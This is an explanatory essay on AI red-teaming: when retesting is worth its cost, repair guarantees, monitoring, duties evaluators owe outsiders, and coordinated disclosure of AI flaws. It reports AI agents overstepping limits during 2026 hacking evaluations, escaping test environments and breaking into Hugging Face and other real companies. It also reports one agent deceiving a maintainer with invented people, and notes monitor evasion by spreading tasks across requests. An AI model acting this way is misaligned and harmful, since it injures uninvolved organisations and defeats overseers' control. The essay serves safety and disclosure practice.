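These puzzles have little to do with whether a developer should accept a free test. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) presents a more relevant exception, showing that Good's theorem doesn't extend to people whose probabilities are imprecise. Few developers could honestly put the chance of an undiscovered flaw at exactly 20%, rather than somewhere between 5% and 40%, so they need a reason to accept even free information. They can usually give one, since a developer that learns of a serious flaw can repair it, but it is harder to show that a test is worth its cost.

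### When the next test is worth its price

A test is worth running if

(chance of an unfound serious flaw) × (chance of finding it) × (share of the harm a fix averts) × (harm) > cost of testing

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a released model has a serious flaw nobody has found, and a test has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The flaw would cause $50 million of harm, and fixing it now would avert half of that. The test's expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $50 million = $1.5 million, so it is easily worth running if it costs $400,000. These figures are invented, and a fuller calculation would also subtract the cost of repairs and false alarms.

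The estimate of harm has to include everyone's losses. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only a tenth of the $50 million, the test is worth $150,000 to the company, which would save money by skipping it. The people who would bear the other $45 million would have good reason to object. Some harms, such as deaths, are also hard to price, and a developer that leaves them out for that reason underestimates the value of testing.

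Each clean result makes the next test less valuable, because it lowers the chance that the model has a serious flaw. After *n* clean results from independent tests, that chance is

0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8)

| Clean results so far | Chance of an unfound flaw | Value of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $1.50 million |
| 1 | 14.9% | $1.12 million |
| 2 | 10.9% | $0.82 million |
| 3 | 7.9% | $0.59 million |
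| 4 | 5.7% | $0.42 million |
| 5 | 4.0% | $0.30 million |

The fifth test is just worth its $400,000 but the sixth isn't, so the developer should stop after five clean results until something changes. It can't justify a sixth test by what a seventh might find, because the seventh would be worth even less. Some risk will remain. A 4% chance of $50 million in harm is an expected loss of $2 million, which this kind of test can no longer reduce at a reasonable price.

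The calculation changes if the same team runs every test. Suppose the team has a 60% chance of finding one kind of flaw and no chance of finding another, and the two kinds are equally likely. Its first test still has a 30% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. After two clean results, though, a third test by the same team is worth only $0.26 million, even though the chance of a serious flaw is still almost 13%. A test by a different team, with a 60% chance of finding the second kind, would be worth $1.64 million, more than the first team's first test. The developer should therefore replace the first team with the second.

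### When repeated testing protects a system

The rule for when to stop testing is based on money. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines when repeated testing and repair would fix every weakness. In each round of its mathematical model, testers find some of the attacks that still work, and the developer repairs those weaknesses before the next round.

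Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the number of possible attacks is finite, the developer will eventually block them all with probability 1. They assume that every attack that still works has at least a fixed positive chance, ε, of being found in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. They also assume that the developer repairs every reported weakness by the next round and that later updates preserve the repairs.

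An attack then survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε. With *N* attacks, the chance that at least one still works after *t* rounds is therefore no more than

*N*(1 − ε)ᵗ

With an ε of 5%, 199 rounds are enough to block all of 1,000 attacks with 95% probability. Blocking a million attacks would take 337 rounds. But if ε fell to 1%, blocking even 1,000 would take 991. The number of rounds depends much more on how hard the attacks are to find than on how many there are. This favours using varied methods over speeding up the old one.

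Developers need less testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into 40 families of 25, and testers try one attack at random in each round. Blocking everything takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair blocks only the attack that testers found, but about 171 if it blocks the whole family.

The guarantee weakens if new tools or longer inputs keep making new attacks possible. The developer still blocks each attack eventually, but may never have all of them blocked at once, and an attacker needs only one that works.

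Testing can slow down over time without losing the guarantee, but not too quickly. If the chance of finding a particular flaw is 1/2 in one round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, testers will eventually find it. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance they never will. A developer that follows the cost calculation and stops completely after five clean results breaks the first condition, so it needs some cheaper way to keep looking.

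Majumdar and Chavan checked their main proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, so the reasoning is probably sound. But it is unclear whether any company meets the proofs' conditions. The teams a developer uses may have no chance of finding some flaws, and further training can weaken a model's earlier refusals.

In the second half of the paper, a developer and an attacker are looking for the same flaw. The developer pays for testing to find it first, and for fast repair to shorten any break-in. The attacker sees these preparations and then decides how hard to search. If the developer's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair is high enough, the attacker gives up because searching is no longer worthwhile.

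In one set of simulations, the attacker succeeded half the time when the developer spent nothing extra, and a third of the time when it paid for extra testing. A smaller increase in testing combined with faster repair gave the same one-third success rate, but cut the average time under attack from 0.33 to 0.20 units. The parameters are illustrative and don't come from real attacks, but the simulations show that a developer with a slow repair process may protect people better by hiring engineers to speed up repairs than by hiring more testers. Majumdar and Chavan model a developer that minimises its own costs, so it knowingly tolerates some attacks when preventing them is too expensive. It will tolerate too many attacks if other people bear most of the losses.

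### Retesting after a repair

One failed attack after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because models don't behave the same way every time. If an attack succeeded on 10% of attempts before the repair, and the repair did nothing, a single retest would still fail to reproduce the attack 90% of the time. The attack would have to fail in 29 independent attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Testers should also try variations of the attack, since the developer may have blocked only the exact wording in the original report.

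After fixing a flaw in a released model, developers need to check whether the repair broke anything. Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping a growing collection of past attacks, all of which a new filter must block, along with harmless requests that it must let through. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. Such a filter may leave someone asking a chatbot about a frightening symptom worse off than the original flaw did.

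### The case against another round

Retesting one model leaves less money for first tests of others. Five tests of the model in the example above cost $2 million and avert about $4.2 million of expected harm. Testing five similar models once each would cost the same and avert $7.5 million. Testers, journalists and governments tend to concentrate on famous models, so a less famous one used in a bank or a benefits office may never be tested. The comparison assumes that the five models are equally dangerous. A developer might reasonably spend the whole budget on one model if far more people depend on it.

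Repetition can also make a test less informative. Developers train models on the attacks that testers have found, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks, and public tests can enter the training data by accident. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce a task's details before solving it. Old attacks are still useful for checking old repairs, but a clean run on them is weak evidence about unknown flaws, so the developer shouldn't count it as one of the five clean results.

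Some developers have already found more flaws than they can fix. Finding another then prevents little harm, and if it prevents none, the test has no value. Spending the money on repairs would do more good. But a developer that could repair its model and chooses not to can't use its own inaction as a reason to stop looking. Outsiders may also benefit from a finding that the developer ignores, for instance if a hospital decides not to buy the product.

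### Practical triggers

With the figures above, a $400,000 test is worth running whenever the chance of an unfound flaw is above about 5.3%. After five clean results that chance is 4.0%, so a modest change is enough to make another test worthwhile. A new tool with a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw would raise the value of the next test from $300,000 to $660,000. If instead a hospital adopted the model and the possible harm doubled, the value would be $600,000.

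Cheap tests need much less justification. Suppose that automatically rerunning old attacks costs $2,000 and has a 10% chance of catching a serious flaw. This is worth doing whenever the chance of a flaw is above 0.08%, which probably covers every change to a widely used product. The size of a retest should therefore depend on the change:

| What has happened | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|
| A small change to the model, a filter or the standing instructions | Automatic rerun of old attacks and harmless requests, with human testers if the results move |
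| A substantially new version of the model | Full campaign before release |
| A new tool, more permissions or longer inputs | Attacks on the whole product that use the new feature |
| New users or a higher-stakes use | Tests by people who know that setting, including the organisation that will use the model |
| A new attack method, a better harness or much cheaper computing | Earlier tests repeated with the new method, harness or budget |
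| A repair | Many attempts at the original attack and its variations, then the automatic rerun |
| A serious incident or near miss | Targeted search for the same weakness in every product that might share it |
| A year without any of these | Short exploratory test by a team with different strengths |

The EU code has a similar structure. Signatories choose when to run lighter tests, such as automated ones, and may set these trigger points by time, training compute, user access, the computing power available to the model when it runs, or what the model can do. If those tests or later incidents raise concerns, signatories widen the assessment or repeat it in full. According to CSET, they must also go through the full process before a significant update.

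Even if a released model hasn't changed, attackers can use newer models to attack it. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded that trend. At the estimated rate, the tasks a model could complete for an attacker would become about six times as long in a year. No calculation shows that a year is the right interval for retesting an unchanged model, and it is probably too long for one that could help cause a disaster.

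### Monitoring and bug bounties

Developers can keep looking for problems through monitoring after formal tests are no longer worth running. Monitoring shows what real users and attackers are doing, including things no tester imagined. But an incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong, as Majumdar and Chavan point out, so it can only prevent a recurrence. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for further testing when early failures are small and reversible, but a poor one when a single failure could kill many people.

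Monitors can also miss things. An attacker may spread a task over many innocent-looking requests, and a confidently wrong medical answer may never look like an incident. Scale AI recommends watching whole sequences of actions instead of judging each request separately. It also recommends that red teams try to complete a harmful task without triggering the monitor. That test matters more when a developer relies on monitoring instead of retesting the model.

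Bug bounties cost less when nothing turns up, because the company pays rewards only for flaws. Suppose that, after the five clean tests, a bounty programme has a 10% chance of finding the remaining flaw in the next year. The programme would be worth about $100,000, so it could be a good investment even though another formal test isn't. The company still has to pay people to read the reports, many of them worthless. Bounty hunters also choose what to attack, and the browser studies found that they don't always choose the same targets as real attackers, so a developer that has just added a payment tool can't assume that a hunter will try it before a thief does.

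Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't monitor other people's copies, and a fix prevents harm only from copies whose owners install it. A retest may still be worthwhile if it produces a warning that users can act on, or stops the developer from releasing a successor with the same flaw.

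## What do evaluators owe the people their tests can harm?

In 2026 some red-teaming exercises harmed outsiders. While evaluators were measuring how well AI models could hack, several of the models broke into real companies or tried to deceive people who had no connection with the test. The public benefits from such tests, but that doesn't entitle evaluators to endanger anyone a model can reach.

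### Research ethics for people outside the study

American rules for research on human subjects rest on the Belmont Report of the 1970s, which set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Computing researchers found these hard to apply, and some had acted unethically. The US Department of Homeland Security therefore set up a commission in 2010 to write new guidance, according to *Four principles*, part of the digital research textbook *Bit by Bit*. The resulting *Menlo Report* (2012) kept the three principles and added respect for law and public interest.

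Suppose a red team wants to attack an AI assistant that books appointments at a hospital. Respect for persons usually requires informed consent. The hospital can agree to an attack on its own system, but it can't consent for the patients whose records the assistant can open. The testers should use invented patient records or ask the real patients for consent. Beneficence requires the testers to weigh what they expect to learn against the harm they might do, and to reduce that harm, perhaps by attacking a copy of the system instead of the live one. The *Menlo Report* also asks researchers to prepare for harm that happens despite their precautions.

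Justice concerns who bears the burden of testing. If the assistant is meant for expensive private hospitals, testing it on a free clinic's patients would be unfair, even at a small risk. Under the fourth principle, testers must obey the law and answer for what they do. The hospital's permission doesn't cover an outside laboratory's computers, even if the assistant can reach them. As a rough check on accountability, Bit by Bit's *Respect for Law and Public Interest* suggests asking whether researchers would be comfortable reading about their methods on the front page of their home-town newspaper.

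These principles are easiest to follow when testers know whom they will affect. Testers can't ask a company for consent if an agent attacks it by mistake, so outsiders depend on evaluators to keep tests from reaching them. In 2026, evaluators repeatedly failed to do this.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got online. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the exercises.

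OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm. An earlier statement by OpenAI (2026) says that they found login details exposed online and used them to access four accounts on four other services.

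OpenAI ran this test itself, so no contractor shared the blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that before the breach, the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage didn't know what the agents had been doing. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

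Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents the next day, and disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch.

Since then, OpenAI has required reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It has also clarified who may stop a run and who may restart one. When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

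### One contractor and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. All six used a test environment run by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that assesses models for several developers. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

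Three organisations were affected. One had the same name as the fictional target of an exercise, and Claude took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Another, a security company, automatically examined harmful software that Claude had published online. That software also ran on other real systems. Claude found the third organisation after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. The earliest break-in was in April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

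Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It had found all three cases by the next day and notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its contractors.

Other developers then reported break-ins during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) learned on 29 July that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Irregular paused the tests, notified the affected parties and added safeguards. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, which Meta didn't name. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta attributed this to an error by its testing partner. Press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, but the AI Incident Database (2026),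 a public catalogue, notes that Meta hadn't confirmed this. Meta's public explanation was about Irregular's mistake, and it is less clear what Meta changed in its own procedures.

Google's case took longest to become public. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found online. Irregular told Google about this at the end of July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google made sure the companies knew but saw no need for a public announcement, because the model had done no damage. Google confirmed the break-ins in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google and Irregular have since changed the testing process.

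Google stresses that Gemini stopped each time it recognised a real company, but by then it was already inside the company's systems. Two of the three companies also had publicly visible login details, so other firms with the same weakness could have learned from an earlier announcement.

### The UK institute's open-internet tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its tests internet access, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

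In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. They worked with GitHub, the website that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users involved. The institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls.

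The finding of no evidence of real-world harm is a fair description of the damage, but respect for persons also forbids deceiving people for an experiment they haven't joined. The maintainer had to deal with invented colleagues because a government institute was measuring a model. Justice is relevant too, since open-source maintainers are often volunteers and the test was far more useful to the institute than to them.

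More cases have since appeared. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) keeps a running list, which includes a May attack on RubyGems, a community-run software library, that outside researchers traced to OpenAI's agents. The Wikimedia Foundation found that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis and tried unsuccessfully to exploit a public note-taking tool. Some of this activity probably happened during training, not testing. A stranger whose website is attacked has the same complaint either way, so the duties below should apply whether a developer calls the run training or testing.

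### Duties before, during and after a test

Before a test, someone should write down which systems the model may attack, which it must leave alone, and who has given permission. The owner of each system has to give that permission. The document should also name the person who approved any reduction in safeguards. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta about this after its incident. AISI's instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how agents could use the open internet. Anthropic's instructions put no limits on where Claude could look.

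Evaluators also need to check that the names of fictional targets aren't already in use. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported a model attacking a real organisation because the organisation had the same name as an invented one. Searching for the name first would have taken minutes. Evaluators can also use addresses that internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, such as those ending in ".test".

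Testers also have to verify that a supposedly isolated system is isolated. In Anthropic's tests, Claude was falsely told that it had no internet access, which made matters worse because it mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise. Before each campaign, someone other than the person who built the environment should try to reach the outside world from inside it. This check isn't enough on its own, since OpenAI's agents exploited flaws nobody knew about. Isolation also needs several layers, so that one unknown flaw isn't enough to let an agent out.

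Somebody has to watch a test while it runs, because harmful runs can be so rare that occasional checks will miss them. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of its 141,006 transcripts at random, it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six harmful ones. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of the alert, but some had been misbehaving for up to three days. Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed for roughly three months. Faster detection would have protected outsiders more than a faster response.

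Evaluators should decide in advance when a run must stop. Any contact with a system outside the agreed scope should end the run automatically, because models can't be relied on to stop themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, but it never stopped for that reason. Evaluators should also limit how long a model can keep trying. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. An agent that is allowed to report a task as impossible has less reason to look for an answer on someone else's server.

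The victims of a break-in need to know quickly so they can replace stolen passwords. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, from finding the cases to contacting the organisations. That seems a reasonable time to confirm what had happened, though passwords that still work may justify a warning within hours.

The evaluator should also pay for the damage. Anthropic says it is helping the organisations repair their systems, and OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and gave it access to models for defence. Neither company's account mentions compensation. Victims still have to investigate, replace passwords and reassure their customers because of a test that someone else chose to run, and they shouldn't have to prove negligence to recover those costs.

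A duty to pay could discourage small non-profits from testing at all. The developer whose model they test could cover them, or they could buy insurance. Paying also makes evaluators count a cost they might otherwise ignore. In the earlier example of repeated $400,000 tests, the fifth test was barely worth running because it would avert about $420,000 of expected harm. If each test also had a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage to outsiders, that would add $100,000 to its expected cost, for a total of $500,000, and the developer should stop after four.

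### When a simulation is enough

A closed simulation can usually show whether a model has a skill. To find out whether a model can break into a certain kind of server, testers can set one up and have the model attack it, without involving anyone else.

Simulations leave out much of the world, including defenders who respond, people who can be fooled, and the many services an attacker might combine. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. AISI says it had never before seen agents use social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security, against real targets. A sealed network with no people in it couldn't have revealed that behaviour.

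Evaluators can recover some of this realism without involving strangers. They can copy public websites and software libraries into the closed network, and volunteers who know about the test can play the maintainers. If agents need something from the internet, a filter can let them download approved tools but block everything they try to send. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and now intends to require staff to justify open internet access each time.

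Realism also creates a danger. Anthropic points out that exercises often include realistic details, so a model that comes across a real company can't easily tell that it has left the exercise. The more convincing a simulation is, the more reliably it must be isolated from real systems, and this isolation is most important when the usual safeguards are off. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

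A test against live outside systems is justified only if a simulation can't answer the question, the answer matters for safety, and the owners of those systems have agreed. An evaluator who can't meet these conditions should accept a less realistic result and report that limitation, because they can repeat a weak test later but can't undo a data theft or an attempt to trick a stranger.

### Who answers for a contractor's mistake

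When models attacked outsiders during Irregular's tests, the developers cited a misconfiguration. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported Irregular's reply that nothing sophisticated had happened and no problems remained open. Security experts criticized Irregular's later review because it added nothing to earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

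Irregular controlled the network, so it had the main duty to check the connection. But the developers supplied the models, agreed to run them without the usual safeguards, and could have read the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the internet connection and reviewed the records more thoroughly, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

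Two companies can each be fully responsible for a break-in that either could have prevented, because one company's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's. A victim should be able to get help and payment from the developer, which is usually richer and easier to identify. The developer and the contractor can then divide the bill under their contract.

A contractor that works for several developers at once also has a duty to warn all of them when it finds a fault in an environment they share. Only Irregular was in a position to see that similar things were happening to models from all four developers. Anthropic's earliest break-in was in April and Google's were in May, so detecting the first promptly might have prevented the others. Contracts should require the contractor to give this warning as soon as it finds the fault, even if that embarrasses one of its clients.

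AISI's case was different because a public body designed the test and chose to run it on the open internet. But the developers supplied their models with safeguards disabled, and a company that does this should ask what the tester will connect the model to. OpenAI has promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident notices with outside testers. These are sensible things to review, though doing so before the summer would have been more useful.

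### The people who do the testing

Testing can also harm the testers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Both expose workers to much the same material, including graphic violence, hate speech, self-harm and child abuse. Social media companies overlooked the effect on moderators for years, partly because the public knew little about their work.

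Red-teamers may also have to take a more active part than moderators, who judge what other people have posted. A red-teamer may spend the day writing as an abuser would and trying to make the model's replies worse. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse et al., 2025) compares this work with that of actors, therapists and conflict photographers, and argues that employers should treat its psychological effects as a workplace safety issue. Both papers rely on comparisons with other jobs, so they give good reasons for precautions but can't show how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm.

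How well testers are protected depends largely on how they are employed. Gillespie and colleagues observe that staff at large AI companies usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, or to voice concerns publicly if they have signed confidentiality agreements. Some outside experts receive credits for using the models, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. Companies also pass work to vendors, often overseas, whose temporary workers are harder to trace and protect. These workers may be exposed to the same material as employees, but without counselling or job security.

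Respect for persons means telling testers beforehand what they are likely to see, and letting them refuse a topic without losing pay or future work. A contractor who will lose the job by refusing hasn't freely agreed. Employers can also limit the hours spent on the worst material, blur images until someone needs to see them, and pay for counselling that continues after a contract ends. Automated attackers can write some of the prompts, but people will still have to read a share of the replies to check the automated scoring.

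Fair pay matters especially when a company recruits people for their experience of prejudice. A tester from a minority group may notice insults that others miss, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become merely transactional. If that knowledge improves the product, the company should pay for it as expertise. It should also let those testers help decide what counts as harm, rather than only supply examples.

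### Material that testers may not create

In Britain, even a willing, well-supported tester risks prosecution for prompting an image generator to see whether it will produce child sexual abuse material, most obviously if the model produces it. Making or possessing such images is a crime, with narrow exceptions, and the law covers computer-generated images that look like photographs. The law protects children, but it also makes it hard for a developer to find out whether its safeguards would stop a criminal.

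The British government tried to solve this problem in November 2025 with an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The measure lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability under set conditions. It also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government said that experts would help design safeguards to prevent leaks of illegal material and support testers' wellbeing.

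Authorisation is better than a general exemption for anyone who claims to be testing, because offenders would make that claim too. But British authorisation doesn't protect a tester under another country's law, so sending an image to a developer abroad could still be a crime. Authorised testers should report what the model did without passing on the image, and should create no more material than they need.

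Evaluators often won't need to create child sexual abuse images to test a model. A developer can search its training data for known abuse images and check whether a filter blocks a request before the model generates anything. The filter check doesn't show what the model would produce if the filter failed. But a developer whose model makes realistic sexual images of adults can assume it could also make them of children, and build its safeguards accordingly, without asking anyone to look at such images.

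## Who should be told about a flaw, and in how much detail?

A report of a flaw can help both the people who need to fix it and the people who hope to exploit it. Sending illegal images as evidence of a flaw can itself be a crime, yet *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found guidance on child abuse material in only one. Testers can usually send other findings legally, but they have to decide who should receive them and in how much detail. Security researchers have argued about that decision for decades, and many now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure.

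### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a payment app lets customers open one another's receipts. She reports the flaw privately to the company, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report, checks it and agrees with her on how long she will keep the details confidential. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days. The company repairs the app and sends out an update. The researcher then publishes her findings, so that customers know why to install the update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

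If a company ignores a researcher's report of a flaw, she can publish her findings when the disclosure deadline passes. If several companies use the same faulty code, she can ask a coordinator, such as the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University, to contact them all.

The deadline matters because someone else may find the flaw before it is repaired. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance each month of discovering it on their own. They have about a 14% chance of finding it first if the company takes three months to repair the app, and an 84% chance if nobody sets a deadline and the repair takes three years. These figures are invented, and the browser studies found that only 4% to 12% of known flaws had a second finder. But a long enough delay can leave customers almost as exposed as immediate publication would, without the warning that publication would give them.

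### Why AI flaws fit this procedure badly

The receipts flaw works every time, so an engineer can confirm it in a minute. A jailbreak may work on 2% of attempts, so an engineer who tries it once will probably see a refusal and may close the report. The engineer would need 149 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. A useful report gives the number of attempts and successes, along with the exact version of the model. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors that they also need to know how the tester reached the model, since the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

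A single jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Companies that receive a report don't share it with one another by default, so the tester has to contact each of them. The companies' reporting forms range from 7 to 53 fields and use different categories of harm. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, to let a tester send one report to several developers and coordinators. This saves work, but each extra recipient could leak the method, so the tester still has to choose recipients carefully.

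Repairs are less definite too, since a model has no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may only cut an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, or block one wording and leave a similar one working. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the flaw will eventually be fixed and that publication will then be fairly safe. For a model, the tester and the developer have to agree on what counts as fixed, perhaps a success rate below a certain level for both the original attack and variations on it.

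A developer that publishes a model's weights can't update other people's copies, so a 90-day deadline achieves little for those copies. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested one of Meta's published models before and after someone had removed its safeguards. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the model's safety score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or free of safeguards.

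Finally, a tester may find a capability instead of a bug. Suppose a model is good at the hardest step of a dangerous task because it is good at science in general. The developer can restrict access or add filters, but there is no faulty part to remove. Other developers' next models will probably have the same skill. Governments and those developers need an early warning, but a detailed public account could show criminals which step to ask about.

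### Arguments for publishing and for withholding

Users can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard about. A bank that knows its assistant leaks account details can disconnect it without waiting for the model's developer. Publication also puts pressure on companies to act. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, mentions major vendors that were slow to respond to a report about language-processing software. Other researchers also need details to correct a mistaken claim. Reviewers cut METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's abilities by more than half because they could read the model's work.

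Secrecy is also unfair to people who don't know the researchers who find flaws. In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues report that researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share findings only with close contacts, which leaves everyone else exposed to a danger they haven't been told about.

But attackers read publications too. Exploiting a software bug often takes some skill, while a working jailbreak may be a paragraph anyone can paste into a chat window. If the method also works on other companies' models, publishing it endangers their users before those companies can respond. The victims of an attack may have had no say in the decision to publish and nothing to gain from it. People already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because they can't find the proper channel for reporting them.

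Testers can avoid much of this conflict by separating the kinds of information in a report. Users need to know that the flaw exists, how serious it is and what they can do about it, but not the exact wording of a jailbreak. Customers and regulators can press a developer if they know the product, the severity and the date of the report. Only people checking the claim or building a defence need the working method, and the tester can give it to them without publishing it.

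Restricting access to the details of an attack slows down research. Outsiders have improved defences by studying published attacks, and a student with no connections may never get access to a restricted one. That is a good reason to publish a method that could do little damage, such as making a chatbot insult its user, but a weak reason to publish a reliable way of getting help with a weapon.

### A graded answer

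The developer should normally get all the details of a flaw at once, through a secure channel. Others should get the details they need to prevent harm or check the claim.

| Information | Others who can reduce the harm | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Within days | When users can protect themselves, and otherwise by the agreed deadline |
| Severity, who is at risk and useful precautions | Within days | Together with the flaw's existence |
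| Evidence, such as counts, model versions, scoring rules and edited transcripts | When they need it to judge the risk | By the deadline, without details that reveal the method |
| Working method | Only if they need it to make or check a repair | After an effective repair, if any remaining harm would be small, and otherwise never |

Besides the model's developer, those who may need to know that a flaw exists are organisations that use the model, other developers whose models may share the flaw, and government bodies that deal with the danger. If even a short description would let a competent attacker work out the rest, the tester should describe the flaw more vaguely or wait longer before telling them. Software researchers already treat a flaw's existence and its technical details separately. Since July 2025, Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, has announced flaws within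 about a week of reporting them, naming the product but withholding the technical details.

To see how the grades work, imagine a city council that uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions about repairs. A researcher adds invented tenants to a test copy of the system and finds that one phrasing of a question makes the assistant reveal another tenant's address in 12 of 200 attempts (6%). Such a leak could be deadly for a real tenant hiding from a violent former partner.

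On the first day she sends the model's developer the phrasing, all 200 transcripts and the version number. She tells the council that the flaw exists and how serious it is, and advises it to cut off the assistant's access to addresses. The council doesn't need the phrasing to do that. Once it has cut off access, it should immediately tell tenants that the assistant may have revealed their addresses. Waiting 90 days would do more to protect the developer's reputation than the tenants, some of whom may need to move.

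She then tries the phrasing on two rival models in the same test system. One reveals an address in 3 of 200 attempts, so she gives its developer the phrasing too. The other reveals none in 200 attempts, but by the rule of three, its true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. She therefore describes the kind of flaw to its developer and offers the phrasing if the security team wants to run a larger test.

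On day 40 the first developer reports a repair. The original phrasing now fails in all 200 attempts, but a variation still works in 2 of 200. They agree that the repair is partial, and the developer adds a filter on outgoing addresses.

On day 90 the researcher discloses the flaw and its severity, and publishes the counts from before and after the repair and the transcripts with the phrasing removed. She gives the full set to a university laboratory, which confirms her count. She doesn't publish the phrasing because the second developer has released the weights of its model, and she doesn't know how many other landlords run copies of it. In her announcement she tells them which version to replace. If those copies go out of use, she can publish the phrasing for other researchers to study.

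### Covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok

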